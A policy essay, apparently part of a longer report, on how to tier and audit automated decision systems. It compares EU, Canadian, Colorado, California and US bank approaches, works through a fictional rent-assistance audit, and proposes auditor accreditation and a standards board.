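| Frontier AI developers | Developer's own commitment | Proposed only | Internal standards, due in January 2027 | Evaluator the developer picks | What the developer allows | What the developer doesn't redact | Developer decides |

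In all seven cases, the organisation under scrutiny either does the checking itself or picks the checker, at least at first. US banks are the clearest exception, since government examiners routinely inspect the validators' work.

Reviewers with deep access can usually publish little of what they find. Bank validation reports are confidential, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. New York's audits are public, but the auditors often had poor data. Platform auditors come closest to combining deep access with public reports, although their tests have often been weak.

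Existing risk tiers mostly change who reviews or approves a system, and rarely make the tests harder. Canada's highest level has the same testing requirements as its lowest, and the EU's high-risk tier leaves most of the testing to companies.

A bad audit result seldom stops a system, although bank staff can restrict a model. An EU provider can't legally sell a high-risk system that fails its conformity assessment, but the provider usually decides whether the system has failed.

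### Five ways to assign a tier

Suppose a city agency buys software to help decide who gets help with their rent. About 40,000 people apply each year. The software recommends refusing 12,000 of them, and a caseworker has to approve each refusal. A family that qualifies gets $500 a month. (All the figures about this agency are invented.) The amount of scrutiny would depend heavily on the rule for assigning tiers:

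| Rule | Where the rent software would fall | How an owner could get a lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| List of uses, as in the EU AI Act | High-risk, because the list includes welfare benefits | Claim that the software only prepares files and doesn't profile anyone |
| Size, as in the Digital Services Act | Below any likely threshold | Count users narrowly, or split one service into several |
| Score, as in Canada | Probably Level II or III | Leave risks unexamined, or collect enough points for safeguards |
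| Materiality, as in US banks | Low | Split one model into several minor ones |
| Consequential decision, as in Colorado | In scope, because the law names public benefits | Claim that the output was only a trivial factor |

Materiality gives the most perverse result. Each wrongful refusal saves the agency $6,000 a year, so software that refuses too many people looks good for the agency's budget.

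A list of uses is probably the hardest rule to game, because an agency can't plausibly deny that its software deals with benefits. But a list omits uses that nobody thought of, and it treats a tool used for ten applicants the same as one used for a million.

### "Consequential decisions" in US state law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI used in "consequential decisions", but it never took effect. Businesses criticised its risk-management and impact-assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the 2024 law's enforcement in April 2026, about two months before it was due to start.

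In May the governor signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose main duties start on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including benefits. To be covered, software must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor. A hiring score with a 30% weight would almost certainly count, although it can fall outside New York City's law.

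The replacement law gives people information and a chance to object, but it doesn't require anyone to audit the software. Companies must say that they use it, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision and let people correct wrong data. They must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

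The law's exclusions could let companies avoid it. It excludes fraud-prevention technology, so a company might describe software that screens benefit claims as a fraud check. It also excludes tools that only summarise files for a person to read, although Canada's directive covers them.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, the day the duties start, and released an interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft's test for material influence was broader than the law itself. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, and objected that the state had published no cost estimate. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger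 rules. Whatever the merits of the Chamber's other points, its request for a cost estimate is reasonable, because legislators need to know what a duty costs to decide which systems it should apply to.

California's rules on "significant decisions" start on the same day but are much narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when software makes the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, and outsiders will struggle to find out how much thought the reviewer gives each case.

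California also exempts many smaller businesses. A company with $20 million in revenue and data on 90,000 people a year is exempt unless it earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing the data. Colorado has no such exemption and also covers nonprofits.

### Setting tiers by the harm to people

It seems best to start with a list of uses, like the EU's, and then sort the systems by what an error could do to someone. The lowest tier would contain systems whose errors are minor or easy to undo, such as software that books appointments. In the middle tier, an error could cost someone a substantial but recoverable amount, for example through a higher interest rate on a car loan. The top tier would contain systems whose errors could deprive people of their home, health, freedom or the money they live on. The rent software belongs there even though it handles only 40,000 applications.

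The number of people affected could raise a system's tier but never lower it. Human approval wouldn't lower it either, unless the owner had measured how often reviewers catch mistakes. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good description of what to measure. It requires that the reviewer have training, access to the main evidence and the power to overrule the software, and not simply defer to it.

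The agency could test its caseworkers by putting 100 fictitious applications in their queue, each with a mistaken recommendation to refuse. If the caseworkers caught only 18, their review would offer applicants little protection.

Owners would still propose tiers for their own systems, so a regulator should check a random sample from the lowest tier each year and publish how many belonged in a higher tier. Canada could run such a check on its Level I systems.

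One objection to any tiered regime is that many small systems can together cause a large harm that no single audit would notice. Suppose a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of good tenants. If five landlords use different tools with this error rate, and the errors are independent, a good tenant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same tool and it judges the tenant the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. Real cases will usually fall in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research that found that when decision-makers share a model, people rejected by one tend to be rejected by all.

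A regulator should therefore count everyone affected by the same underlying model, across all the supplier's customers, when it sets the tier. The supplier can provide most of this information. The count would miss harm that adds up across unrelated systems, such as dozens of different apps that each make it slightly harder to claim a benefit. To find that harm, the regulator would have to study what happens to the people affected as well as audit the software.

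### Could a tier have a numerical safety target?

Engineers who design industrial safety systems tie each tier to a number. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, the level sets how often it may fail when needed:

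| Level | Acceptable failures when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose the level by working back from the acceptable risk. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every 10 years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once every 50,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail in at most one emergency in 5,000, so it needs SIL 3.

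The standard also calls for assessors to be more independent at higher levels, from another person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. An audit regime could copy this directly.

The failure rates are harder to copy. Even IEC 61508 doesn't require engineers to calculate one for software. Valves wear out more or less at random, and engineers have records of how often. A software fault produces the same error whenever the same conditions occur, so for software the standard prescribes development and testing methods that get stricter with each level.

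Discrimination raises further problems. People often disagree about whether a difference in refusal rates is discrimination or has a legitimate cause, whereas engineers can agree on whether a valve closed. Nobody can settle this by looking at one decision, because this kind of discrimination is a pattern across many. Wrongful refusals are also much easier to miss than explosions, since a family that is refused help with the rent may move away. An average error rate can hide who is harmed. Software that wrongly refuses only one applicant in 1,000 may seem excellent even if all of those applicants have the same disability.

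An agency has to decide whether its software is good enough to use, and without a limit on errors it can describe almost any result as acceptable, as some DNA laboratories did. Some people would object to any limit on principle, because allowing one wrongful refusal in 100 seems to treat that one as acceptable. A family with a legal right to a benefit still has that right when the agency is within its limit, which is a good reason to keep individual appeals whatever the error rate.

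A limit can also become a target. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that if reducing bias costs money, companies will be under pressure to get as close to the permitted maximum as they can. Publishing the measured error rate, not just the fact that the system passed, would give owners some reason to do better than the limit requires.

### From a named risk to a grade

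A limit is useful only if there is a test that measures the right thing. The audit company Eticas has tried to build a general method for this. Its taxonomy, described by Galdon Clavell and colleagues, lists the mechanisms by which each risk could occur. The auditor tests each mechanism and scores the result for severity from 0 to 5, and the worst score determines the grade. A separate label indicates whether the problem was isolated or widespread.

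Different mechanisms can have different thresholds. The threshold for the worst severity is 60% when a model leaks personal information from text it has been given. It is only 30% when the model leaks information memorised from its training data, because the people concerned may not know that the model has it.

The method also shows where a test is missing, which is more honest than not mentioning the problem. For example, Eticas lists leaks between different customers of the same system as a mechanism but doesn't have a test for them yet.

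The thresholds are still a matter of judgement, and Eticas calls the published ones a first attempt. It has run the full method on public benchmark results for only two of its ten risk categories, privacy and bias. Because Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its thresholds private, a regime that relied on such grades would need a public body to set the thresholds.

The named risk for the rent software would be that it refuses eligible families. The mechanisms might include misread documents, outdated income records and rules that don't suit people with irregular pay. An auditor should test each mechanism separately.

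### Minimum tests for each tier

The following minimum requirements would make scrutiny rise with the possible harm. The exact numbers are only a starting point.

| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The owner | The owner, and an outside auditor checks the work | An auditor the regulator assigns |
| Minimum tests | Accuracy on 100 recent cases | Error rates for each main group, with margins of error | Also a review of refusals, and a test of how often staff catch mistakes |
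| When to repeat | After a material change | Every two years and after a material change | Every year, and before a material change goes live |
| What is public | The tier and the reasons for it | Also the pass marks and results | Also the faults found and how the owner fixed them |
| After a failure | Owner sets a date for the repair | Regulator sets a deadline | The system stops making the affected decisions until it passes |

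In the middle tier, the auditor checks evidence from the client's own tests, as Lam and colleagues do in New York. They also cite ISAE 3000, the accounting standard behind most platform audits, under which criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A pass mark that the agency chose alone would hardly be neutral.

Suppose the regulator decides before the audit that at most 5% of the rent software's refusals may be wrong, because caseworkers made mistakes at about that rate without it. The limit applies to applicants as a whole and to each group at particular risk. The software passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its rate of wrong refusals is below 5%, so it is unlikely to pass through luck in a small sample.

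The auditor starts by asking housing charities who seems to get refused unfairly, and hears about people whose pay varies from month to month. The auditor then mixes 600 randomly chosen refusals with approved applications, and experienced caseworkers decide them all again without knowing which were refused.

The caseworkers find that 15 of the 600 refusals (2.5%) were wrong. The upper confidence limit is about 4%, so the software passes overall. But 90 of the 600 applicants had irregular pay, and nine of the mistakes were in this group. The auditor therefore samples another 300 refusals of people with irregular pay, and the caseworkers find 36 mistakes. The error rate is 12%, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 16%, so the software fails for this group.

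The auditor then checks how the software calculates income. The software multiplies the latest month's pay by 12, so one good month can make a poor family appear to earn too much to qualify. About 1,800 people with irregular pay are refused each year, and about 216 families miss out on the benefit because of this fault. A full audit would also test for wrongful approvals, which cost taxpayers money.

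If the caseworkers decide 1,800 cases, including the approved ones, at $50 each, their time costs $90,000. The 216 families would lose about $1.3 million in a year, so the audit is easily worth it if the agency acts on the result.

Most small firms wouldn't have to pay for an audit on this scale, because most of their software would be in the lowest tier, where a test on 100 recent cases should take a few days at most. If a small organisation buys top-tier software, the supplier can commission one main audit for all its customers. A $150,000 audit shared among 300 customers would cost each $500. They would still have to do a brief local check, since the software may make more mistakes with their applicants than with other customers' applicants.

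The hardest case is a small supplier whose product could do serious harm. California's approach would often exempt it, but a family that wrongly loses its home is harmed just as much when the supplier is small. If the product is worth having, it would be better for the government to subsidise the audit than to waive it.

### Who should be allowed to audit

The auditor of the rent software has to be able to draw a sample, understand the rules on benefits and find a fault in a calculation. Few people can do all of this, so the work probably needs a team, and the agency needs a way to check that the team is competent.

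The UK is trying to build a profession before it certifies audit firms. The government's 2025 roadmap judged the market too young for general requirements that organisations could be certified against, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). The government has since launched the consortium it promised, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. Besides the skills framework, the consortium will produce a voluntary code of ethics and work out what information auditors need from companies (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*).

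The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are responsible for much of the measurement work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. The roadmap also promised a fund for new assurance methods. techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced an event in September 2026 to review the first year.

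Better training should help auditors who want to do a good job, but a voluntary code will do less to change those who don't. Gujarat's regulator recertified its pollution auditors every two years, yet many still reported false readings while the factories were paying them.

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on AI audits. One creates a public state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The other, Senate Bill 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems. An earlier version had one set of standards for legal compliance, a more demanding set for safety, and procedures for suspending or removing auditors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the final law kept it, the power to remove auditors is probably the most important part, because an auditor who can't lose registration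 has less reason to be careful.

Accreditation also raises the question of who checks the accreditors. Lam and colleagues use the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" to describe how distrust moves from companies to their auditors, who then need auditing themselves. Random re-tests can end this regress because they check an auditor's result against the system itself instead of adding more paperwork. Auditors who repeatedly miss faults that re-tests find should lose their accreditation.

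The rules should also cover auditors' use of AI, which could make testing much cheaper. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that using several AI reviewers may add less than it seems, because they can miss the same faults. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, *n* reviewers are equivalent to only *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten AI reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. An accredited auditor should therefore have people, or an unrelated system, repeat some of the checks.

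An auditor should not design the repair either. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for compulsory audits by professionals under government oversight, covering a system's data, its model and how people use it. In its example, an insurer's software overcharges some neighbourhoods because it relies on old accident data. The auditor finds the fault, plans the repair and introduces new controls. If the same auditor came back the next year, it would be judging its own work. The auditor would do better to explain the fault and leave the repair to the insurer.

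### A board to keep the tests current

A regulator that wrote detailed tests into law would soon have to change them. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new model, began to accept images and then to produce them. In 2023 the program AutoGPT used a language model to carry out multi-step plans, something the model's internal audits had not tested for. A test can also lose its value once it is public, because developers may train on the questions, even by accident.

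They therefore propose an AI audit standards board, a permanent body that would keep revising audit standards. Developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI would take part. The board would cover AI systems, the governance of the companies that build them, and particular uses. For example, standards would be stricter for software that designs dental implants than for software that designs car parts, and stricter for car parts than for game content.

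The case for the board rests mostly on comparisons with accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Manheim and colleagues don't measure whether such boards make audits better. One of their main models, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board may be a closer model, because Congress created it in 2002 to set standards for audits of public companies and inspect the firms that do them.

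Manheim and colleagues favour broad principles, with rules the board can adapt, because fixed rules will be incomplete and too restrictive. But broad principles can be too easy to satisfy, as the DNA standard was, so the board would have to turn each one into a test that a system could fail.

It is also unclear who would control the board. The proposal leaves the board's funding, structure and powers for companies, auditors and governments to work out, and acknowledges that a board alone wouldn't prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. One solution would be for the regulator to set the tiers and pass marks while the board updates the methods. For the rent software, the regulator would set the 5% limit, and the board would say how to draw the sample and which groups to examine.

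Each method could expire after two years unless the board renewed it, which would make early standards less likely to become fixed. The board could also keep some test cases secret so that suppliers couldn't train their systems on them. If a new method was late, the old one would stay in force until the new one was ready, so regulators wouldn't need to postpone the duties themselves, as the EU did.

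### Changes, publication and consequences

The regime also needs a rule for which changes to a system require a new audit. Colorado's act usefully defines a "material update" as one that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to affect the system's output or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count if they have no such effect. Developers must also keep version numbers and lists of changes for at least three years, so an auditor could check whether they had left out an important change.

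Some systems change without an update because they keep learning or because different people start to apply. The agency could watch for this by tracking each group's refusal rate monthly. If the rate for people with irregular pay rose from 30% to 40%, for example, the auditor would test the software again.

After the rent software fails its audit, it may still recommend approvals, but caseworkers decide every application from people with irregular pay without seeing its recommendation. Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations would be too slow, because the software would wrongly refuse about 36 more families in that time.

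The supplier changes the software to use average pay over six months. This is clearly a material update, so the auditor tests the new version on past applications before it goes live. Caseworkers review 300 of its refusals of people with irregular pay, deciding each case again, and find six mistakes. The error rate is 2%, with an upper limit of a little over 4%, so the software passes. The supplier must also tell every other agency that uses the old version.

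The agency publishes the 12% error rate, the cause and the result of the new test, but it doesn't have to publish the code or anyone's application. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report a fault even if the company fixes it before the audit ends. Otherwise a company can use the audit to find its mistakes without consequence, and the public never learns how often it makes them. They also suggest that auditors be suspicious of a company with no record of faults it found itself. Owners should get a lighter penalty for faults they report before the audit, or they will have a reason to hide them.

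A small fine would have little effect on this agency, which saves about $1.3 million a year by leaving the fault in place. A large fine on a public body would mostly move money from one part of the government to another. A better remedy would be to require the agency to review the past year's 1,800 refusals of people with irregular pay and pay the families it wrongly refused what they should have received. That would remove the saving and help the people the fault had harmed. A private company that ignored a failed audit should also face a fine larger than the money it saved.
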